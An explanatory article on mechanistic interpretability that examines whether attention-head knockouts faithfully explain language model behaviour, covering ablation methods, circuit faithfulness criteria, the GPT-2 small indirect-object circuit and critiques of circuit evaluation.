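# Do attention-head knockouts give faithful explanations of language model behaviour?

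## Attention heads, knockouts and circuits

In an attention-head knockout, a researcher disables one or more of a language model's attention heads, the units that move information between the words of a text, and measures how the model's output changes. Knockouts are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the internal parts of trained neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Researchers use knockouts to argue that a small group of heads, called a circuit, produces a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Whether a knockout can show this is disputed, and the answer depends on what a head is, what disabling it means and how the result is measured.

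### The residual stream and the attention head

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. For one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, the stream h changes as follows:

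h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. At each token position, a head computes a query from the stream and compares it with keys computed from the streams at that position and every earlier one. The closer a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight for its position, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. In this way, it picks out certain earlier tokens and adds part of what their streams contain to the stream at the current token. Researchers say that the head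 attends to those tokens, reads from their streams and writes to its own.

Each head's result is a short vector, and the stream is much wider. Standard code stacks the results r₁, r₂, … of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by a single matrix, the output projection W. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one cuts W into a block for each head, the product becomes a sum:

W · [r₁, r₂, …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

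Knocking out a head therefore means replacing its term in this sum. The equation also shows that this should be done before the projection, where each head has its own slice of numbers. After the projection, any single number in the block's output can contain contributions from all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, warns that zeroing a head-sized slice at that point does not remove a head.

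The induction head is probably the best-known kind of attention head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties and tests them on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, the head attends to that B (prefix matching) and raises B's logit (copying). It therefore continues a repeated sequence whatever A and B are. To do this, it needs a head in an earlier layer to record, in the residual stream at each token, which token came just before. The induction head finds B by matching the current token against those records.

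A pair of heads that work together in this way is a simple circuit. More generally, a circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers credit with a given behaviour. The standard example is a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified in *Interpretability in the Wild*. These heads complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

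### Replacing a head's output

A knockout, technically called an ablation, replaces a component's output with an uninformative value while the rest of the model runs as usual. Three replacement values are common.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a transformer. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing the head can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and Huang notes that such values never occurred in training.

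Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This erases whatever varies across the set and leaves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names rather than over the task sentences, in which one name always occurs twice. Averaging over the task sentences would have preserved the fact of the repetition, which the model can use to solve the task.

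Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on another prompt, often a "corrupted" copy of the original with one decisive detail changed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard mean and resample ablation as more principled than zeroing because they keep the model nearer its usual range of activity. Both methods still leave some information intact. If a head contributes the general information that a name should come next, and every prompt in the reference set also calls for a name, the knockout does not remove that contribution.

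Researchers often measure a knockout's effect with the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer ("Mary" in the example above) minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer ("John"). They average this difference over many prompts.

Researchers also need a way to choose which heads to knock out. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, backwards from the output. A quicker method is top-k selection, which scores every head separately and keeps the k highest. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, did this for models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is left or right of another. They ran the model on an image and on a second image with the two objects swapped, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and scored the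 head by how far the copy restored the first answer. Because this method tests heads one at a time, it doesn't show whether the top k work together. To find that out, researchers have to intervene on the whole set.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

Researchers can intervene on a set of heads, or circuit, in two ways. In a removal test, they disable only the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. In a keep-only test, they disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much remains. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the removal test as a test of necessity and the keep-only test as a test of sufficiency.

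In an invented example, a model's average logit difference on some task is 4.0. Ablating all heads lowers it to 0, keeping only the circuit lowers it to 3.4, and removing only the circuit lowers it to 1.0. Keeping only the circuit therefore preserves 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%, of the behaviour, while removing it loses (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0, or 75%.

The two percentages measure different things. If each group of heads added a fixed amount to the logit difference, both would estimate the circuit's share of the work, and removing a circuit worth 3.4 would leave 0.6. Removing it leaves 1.0, so the two groups working separately produce a total of 4.4, which is more than the whole model produces. The groups may duplicate some of the work, or the outside heads may do more once the circuit is gone. Neither percentage alone can distinguish these explanations, because the keep-only test measures how well the circuit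 works without the other heads, and the removal test measures how well the other heads work without the circuit.

The two answers can be much further apart than 85 and 75. Two more invented cases mark the extremes, again for a model with a full score of 4.0 and an all-ablated score of 0:

| Case | Circuit kept | Circuit removed | Share surviving keep-only | Share lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
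| The example above | 3.4 | 1.0 | 85% | 75% |
| A second, identical circuit exists elsewhere | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% | 0% |
| The circuit is one link in a chain that needs other heads | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row has a close counterpart in real models. In Ministral3-3B, which has 832 heads in its language component, Stöhr and colleagues ablated the seven top-ranked heads and found that less than 10% of the behaviour remained. When they kept those seven and ablated all the others, the behaviour also vanished. Across their three models, more than half of the behaviour survived only when they left 71% to 100% of the heads intact. A paper that reported only the removal test could have presented seven heads as the mechanism for judging left and right. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model and that a few heads are indispensable to it.

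The percentages also depend on how the scores are normalised. Barez and colleagues divide by the full model's score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first subtract the score of the model with everything ablated. Both methods give the same percentages in the invented example because that baseline is 0. If it were 1.0 and the other three numbers stayed the same, subtracting it would change the share surviving from 85% to 80% and the share lost from 75% to 100%.

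### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and most later work starts from them. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the components in X are active. F(C) is then the result of a keep-only test. The symbol ∖ means "without".

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

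|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

In the invented example, the gap is 0.6. It is an absolute value because a circuit can also outperform the full model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models label sentences from examples in the prompt, and found about two dozen heads that push against the label seen most recently. Knocking them out nearly tripled the margin in favour of the right answer. A circuit that leaves out such heads can score well over 100%, in which case it represents the model poorly.

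Completeness requires that the circuit contain everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues motivate it with the two-identical-circuits case from the table, where either circuit alone is perfectly faithful and yet half of the story. Their test is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still match:

for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

When K is empty, this is the faithfulness gap, as Niels and Iván observe in a post on the forum LessWrong. When K is the whole circuit, it compares a model with everything ablated to a model with only the circuit removed, which is the removal test. In the invented example, that comparison gives a gap of |0 − 1.0| = 1.0, larger than the faithfulness gap of 0.6. The keep-only and removal tests are therefore the two extremes of the completeness criterion, and all the partial knockouts fall between them.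 A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check in practice, so Wang and colleagues sampled them at random, by class of head, and by a greedy search for the subsets with the largest gaps.

Minimality rules out passengers:

for every component v in C there should be some subset K of C, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The subset K is needed because heads can be redundant. If a circuit contains two identical sub-circuits, removing a head from either one changes nothing, so that head looks useless unless its duplicate is also knocked out.

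More than one circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal for the same task. Niels and Iván imagine a component A that does a task perfectly, alongside two others that always output −1 and +1 and so cancel out. A alone meets the criteria, but so does the set of all three components, because removing either constant leaves the other uncancelled.

The vocabulary has also changed since 2022. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of behaviour left after removing the circuit, where the ideal is 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by how far the circuit's whole distribution over next tokens diverges from the model's, so lower is better. "Faithfulness score" still most often means the share of the full model's performance that remains in a keep-only test, which is 85% in the invented example.

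### From a score to an explanation

A faithful explanation, by contrast, correctly states how the model produces the behaviour. Miller and colleagues write that the aim is to explain behaviour in a way that reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, but they and others actually measure the similarity between two sets of outputs. A list of heads can score 85% even if no one has proposed what any of them does. With the two identical circuits, the statement "the model does this by means of circuit one" would score 100% even though it is only half true.

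*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the method, holds that ablation does provide faithful explanations, because a head whose removal degrades performance must have been contributing causally. The review adds caveats about unnatural activations and heads that serve several purposes. Even without these caveats, the argument supports only the claim that the head contributes, not any claim about what it contributes.

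Huang sets out the possible claims as a ladder of five rungs, each stronger than the one before. Applied to a head that supposedly copies a repeated token, they run roughly like this:

1. Correlation: the head's activity goes along with the behaviour, for example because it attends to the earlier token whenever the model copies correctly.
2. Decodability: someone can train a small classifier to read the token's identity from the head's output. The model itself may make no use of that information.
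3. Intervention effect: disabling the head makes copying worse, on fresh prompts and by more than disabling comparable heads does.
4. Specific causal contribution: disabling the head harms copying more than it harms other tasks.
5. Mechanistic role: the head finds the earlier token and passes on its identity, and the model copies by that route.

The fourth rung requires a measure of specificity, which Barez and colleagues define as the effect on the target task divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control tasks. Removing the invented circuit worsened performance on its own task by 3.0. If it also worsened performance on a single unrelated task by 3.0, its specificity would be 0.5, which would suggest that the heads do some general job that both tasks depend on. For the fifth rung, Huang asks for further kinds of experiment, such as changing the input in a controlled way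 and checking that the head's output changes as the explanation predicts.

The dispute over head circuits is about which rung a knockout reaches. A knockout that lowers performance by more than suitable controls do is a third-rung result, and Huang places his own evidence from GPT-2 small on that rung. Wang and colleagues claim the fifth rung for their circuit, in which each class of heads has a stated job. They base this claim on attention patterns and interventions along single paths between heads, as well as knockouts.

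## The case that head knockouts reveal a mechanism

Before knockouts became common, researchers often explained a transformer's output by plotting which words its heads attended to. A head that linked "her" to "lawyer", for example, seemed to be resolving the pronoun. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces how researchers lost confidence in this practice. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. That year, Serrano and Smith also found that deleting heavily attended words often changed little, while deleting lightly attended ones sometimes changed a great deal.

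The review distinguishes faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, which match what people expect. Watching a model run can't establish faithfulness, because a pattern that accompanies a behaviour may have no influence on it. Disabling the head tests for that influence. The review reports that some heads with readable patterns are dispensable, while some with opaque patterns are critical. It also cites Basile and colleagues, who ablated heads associated with countries. The model got worse at geography questions but kept its accuracy in other categories, which suggests that those heads play a role in answering geography questions.

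The review also notes several limits. Different performance measures can rank the same heads differently. Most ablation studies test whether heads are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. Inferring a head's importance from a knockout also assumes that components are independent, so that removing head A has the same effect whether or not head B is present. This assumption often fails because heads receive each other's output through the residual stream.

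Knocking out heads one at a time is not enough to make a persuasive case for a circuit. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small remains the standard example because "Interpretability in the Wild" combined knockouts with several other kinds of evidence to support it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied sentences that introduce two people and then name one again as the giver of something. In the earlier example, Mary and John go to the store, and John gives a drink to someone. John is the subject, and the correct completion is Mary, the indirect object. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

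A short algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this algorithm, with the heads divided into seven classes. The "S" in "S-Inhibition" stands for "subject".

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the subject's first mention, record which name came just before |
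| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the subject's second mention, find the first mention and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same information by another route, using the Previous Token heads' records |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, read that information and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
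| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are disabled |

These add up to 26 heads, which matches the total in the preprint's abstract. Wang and colleagues count 28 in the conference abstract. That number is probably left over from an earlier draft, since their workshop abstract has it too.

The three-step algorithm does not include the Negative Name Movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers the training loss when it predicts the wrong name.

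### Tracing the heads by path patching

An ordinary knockout measures everything a head does, including its effects through later heads. To find out which heads act on which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which alters what one head sends to one destination. It requires a task prompt and a copy of it with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the copy has no single right answer. The method has four steps:

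1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the task prompt again, but give one head (the sender) its output from the copy. Hold every other head at its recorded output, so that the change can't travel through other heads. The MLPs run as usual.
3. Record what now arrives at the destination, which may be the logits or another head's query, key or value.
4. Run the task prompt once more, changing only the destination to the recorded value, and measure the effect on the logit difference.

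Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Patching three heads in the later layers greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it. They called the first three Name Movers and the other two Negative Name Movers. On average, the Name Movers placed 59% of their attention on the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head's attention depends on its query, so they patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries and found four heads with a strong influence on them. Patching all four at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from the indirect object and towards the subject's first mention, so they named the four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject).

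The S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to the subject's second mention, so they must read something that earlier heads wrote there. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' values revealed two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads, and patching the Induction heads' keys revealed the two Previous Token heads. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' keys revealed one more Duplicate Token head and two more Induction heads, all with less distinct attention patterns.

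That left the question of what the S-Inhibition heads pass on. They could be passing on the name to avoid ("John"), its position in the sentence, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had random names in the original positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the two names had swapped places in the first clause, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. With both kinds of information inverted, it fell to −3.16. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

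logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is inverted, while t is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is inverted. The formula summarises the six results and doesn't predict new ones. Still, by changing one kind of information at a time, the experiment shows what the S-Inhibition heads contribute, whereas disabling them would show only that the model needs them. Huang puts only this kind of evidence on the top rung of his ladder.

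Wang and colleagues used the same method to trace the position information back to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-Inhibition heads. Altering the names but not the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. They didn't work out how the Induction heads, which normally help to continue a repeated sequence, supply position information. They also list checks on the weights of both types of head that they skipped for lack of time.

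### How the circuit scored on its own criteria

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit with mean ablation. When they kept only the circuit, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the widely quoted faithfulness score of 87%. They kept each head only at the token positions where it has a role in the circuit, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions.

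However, the 26 heads achieved the 87% with every MLP intact. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do the task without them. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role in the task largely unexplained.

The circuit met the minimality criterion, in some cases narrowly. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. The smallest contribution was about 1% of the full logit difference. With two of the three Duplicate Token heads removed, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the Backup Name Movers, the corresponding drop was from 0.45 to 0.41.

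The circuit fell short on completeness. It behaved much like the full model when Wang and colleagues removed the same random subsets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both. But a greedy search for the subsets that produced the largest gaps between the two found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't identify what the circuit was missing.

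They also built a naive circuit of 13 heads for comparison. It had the Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads and Previous Token heads, but only two Induction heads, two Duplicate Token heads and no Negative or Backup Name Movers. Its faithfulness was comparable to the full circuit's, so the faithfulness score did not distinguish the full circuit from one with half as many heads. Random and class-by-class knockouts did show that the naive circuit was less complete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

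### Evidence from weights and new prompts

Some of the best support for the circuit comes from the heads' weights rather than from knockouts. A head's weights include a fixed matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, multiplied it by this matrix and converted the result to logits. This simulates what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For each Name Mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Negative Name Movers, they reversed the sign of the matrix and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

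This test does not disable any part of the model, so unnatural activations and backup heads cannot explain the result. Unlike a drop in logit difference, it also directly tests the claim that these heads copy names.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the proposed roles outside the task, on random sequences of tokens followed by an exact repeat. Of all 144 heads, the two Previous Token heads attended most strongly to the preceding token. Two of the Induction heads ranked in the top five for attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and two of the Duplicate Token heads ranked in the top three for attending to the earlier copy. The third Duplicate Token head did not show this behaviour on these sequences.

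If the model finds its answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

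This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The prediction was also only partly right. If the model followed the algorithm exactly, it would have no name left to output once both names repeat, but it still preferred the right one about three times in four.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts and found that it did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

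| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The knockout procedure produced this result. The circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads only at the subject's second mention, because no other name repeats in the original task. When Mary also occurs twice, the keep-only test ablates those heads at her second mention. The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition and suppresses his name, which happens to be correct. The full model detects both repetitions, and one of its S-Inhibition heads splits its attention between them.

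Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again on the altered prompts. They recovered every head in the original circuit, plus some additional connections from other tokens. So the original list of heads generalized to new sentences better than the three-step algorithm did.

### Comparison with ideal and random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by turning criteria much like those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

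- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of all prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one. As a reference, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting connections in them. Cutting a real connection should usually have a larger effect than cutting one of these.

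The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic, built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit that completes a span of years with a later year.

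| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

GPT-2 small was the only model in the group that was not a toy or a compiled program, and both of its circuits failed all three tests. The docstring circuit passed one test, but that result is doubtful because fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones, according to an appendix to the paper.

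A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still match the model closely. One that recovered 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, because it would never outscore the model. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other discovered circuits did so on 3% to 10%. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

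Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests that compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% the size of the full model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. They conclude that the discovered circuits do not strictly match the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

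In the removal tests, disabling the entire model with resample ablation did less harm than disabling only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This can happen because resampling every component amounts to running the model normally on a different prompt, whereas resampling only the circuit mixes activity from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against judging a circuit by a removal test alone.

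### What the case establishes and assumes

For GPT-2 small on these templates, the case is strongest for the Name Movers. Path patching identified them, their weights copy names, and their attention shifts as expected when the S-Inhibition heads' contribution changes. There is also good evidence for the position signal from the S-Inhibition heads, but less for the account of how earlier heads produce it. Treating these findings as an explanation of how the model does the task also requires assuming that a single circuit handles all the prompts and that it is enough to explain the model's successes.

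Wang and colleagues averaged their results over all the templates and both orders of the names, so a mixture of mechanisms could look like one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits for one prompt at a time. For each word that a head attends to, the method identifies the contributions from earlier components that caused the attention. It requires no patching and no second prompt, yet its circuits overlap heavily with those from path patching, which is independent support for the original list of heads. But in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into distinct clusters depending on which name came first, and heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Franco and colleagues interpret these as distinct mechanisms for identifying the indirect object. The averaged circuit may therefore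 include the right heads but merge several ways of using them.

A greater limitation is that the model's errors have almost no effect on an average score, because GPT-2 small gets about 99% of the prompts right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the errors separately. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the right answer.

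Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. Restoring heads at 63 further positions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a matching structure raised the share of reproduced errors to 41.3% at most. Most of the 137 newly reproduced errors arose through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Giving the original circuit only the altered signal from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers reproduced 120 of the 137.

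Part of that altered signal came from the object in the sentence, which the three-step algorithm does not use. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads drew from the object word, for example by substituting "snack" for "bone", the extended circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The errors occur on fewer than 1% of prompts, but reproducing three-quarters of them took a circuit more than three times as large as the original, which consists of 26 pairs of heads and positions.

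## The case that a high faithfulness score is not an explanation

The indirect-object circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's successes but few of its errors. Critics of circuit research see a general problem in results like this, which is that a circuit's outputs can closely match the model's while many accounts of what happens inside the model remain possible. The moderate criticism is that a score has no clear meaning until researchers specify the ablation. The stronger one is that quite different circuits can pass the same tests even under the same ablation.

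### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to an ablation could change faithfulness scores considerably. They conclude that the scores reflect researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do.

To complete the sentence about Mary and John, for example, a model must work out that a name comes next and then choose between the two names. Mean ablation over sentences that also call for a name preserves the information that a name comes next, so in a keep-only test the circuit only has to choose which one. With zero ablation, it has to do both. The same heads could score 90% on one test and 20% on the other even if both tests were run correctly. "The correct circuit for this task" therefore has no definite meaning until researchers specify the ablation method. *Are Causal Neuron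 Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which concerns groups of neurons rather than heads, reports a case in which zero and resample ablation led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

Researchers can answer this objection by stating which ablation they used and limiting their claims to what it tests. For example, the modest claim that "these heads choose between two names when the context already calls for a name" could be true. Limiting claims in this way does not answer the stronger objection, which applies even to modest claims.

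### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up their argument as "validation is not identification". They take the term "identification" from econometrics. Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who did not. The course caused the difference only if the two groups would otherwise have earned the same. Economists call a condition like this an identification assumption, and they state it so that others can dispute it. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers often report faithfulness or the size of an ablation's effect without stating the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from these numbers. They name three such assumptions for methods that patch a model's components, and all three apply to head knockouts.

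Circuit completeness is the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour. It fails whenever other heads or MLPs also contribute. A test that keeps only the chosen components and knocks out the rest can miss this failure. For example, if a model has two identical circuits that can each produce the behaviour alone, keeping just one gives a high faithfulness score even though the other is left out.

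Pathway exclusivity is the assumption that the intervention does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. A backup head violates this assumption by taking over from a disabled head, so the measured drop understates what the disabled head normally does. Lin and Liu also cite Makelov and colleagues, who patched one direction in a model's activity and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change by patching a direction at right angles to it.

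Metric sufficiency is the assumption that the measurement captures the property of interest. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. Knocking it out might stop the model from predicting a name, but the logit difference between the two names would stay the same. A researcher who looked only at that difference would conclude that the head plays no part in completing the sentence.

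Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumptions behind the indirect-object circuit and for not engaging with the problem of parallel pathways. The second criticism is too harsh, because Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers, found that other heads took over, and added those heads to the circuit. They also tested completeness directly and reported that the circuit fell short. But they did not say how their causal claim should change as a result, which is one of the things Lin and Liu want every such paper to do.

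Lin and Liu also consider the reply that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They answer that researchers who take this view can avoid the requirement by dropping causal language. Their argument shows that a high faithfulness score is not sufficient for a causal claim, but it does not show that any particular circuit is wrong. To show that, someone has to produce rival explanations that pass the same tests.

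### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with networks small enough to let them list the candidates. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute even this simple function in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

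Méloux and colleagues enumerated the network's circuits, ran each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each of the 85 circuits had 536 such assignments on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. Most of these explanations contradict each other about which neurons matter or what the neurons compute.

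They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those steps. This test is stricter than matching outputs, but both algorithms passed it, in 159 placements altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to save computing time. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

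It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The networks had no attention heads, and their functions had only four possible inputs, which limits how many candidate explanations a test can rule out. The number of explanations also fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more functions at once, up to four. A language model uses the same components for a vast number of tasks, which might narrow the explanations further. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

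Méloux and colleagues suggest that if an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. That is a reasonable standard for a tool, but a faithful explanation has to describe correctly how the model produces the behaviour, and two incompatible descriptions cannot both be correct.

### Several sufficient circuits in one language model

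Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether it returns the same heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the head's output. They adjusted only these gates, not the model's weights, to make the model predict the correct text as well as possible. They then continued the adjustment twice, once with a slight pressure to open every gate and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under both pressures, interfering if it stays closed under both, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure.

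They did this ten times, from different random starting points, for each of three kinds of task in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Heads that facilitated in all ten runs | Heads that facilitated in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

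Hardly any head was needed for syntax in every run, though most were useful in at least one. In the smallest model, 72% of heads were labelled as facilitating in at least one run and 57% as interfering in at least one, so at least 29% received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient and overlap little, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If they are right, the claim that a head helps with syntax is incomplete unless it specifies which other heads are active.

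The table is a strict test of overlap because a head that misses a single run drops out of the middle column. In a typical run, about 26% of heads facilitated syntax. Ten random selections of that size would cover about 95% of all heads, but the actual runs covered only about 70%, so the runs overlapped more than chance would predict. The mathematics results also show a substantial group of stable heads.

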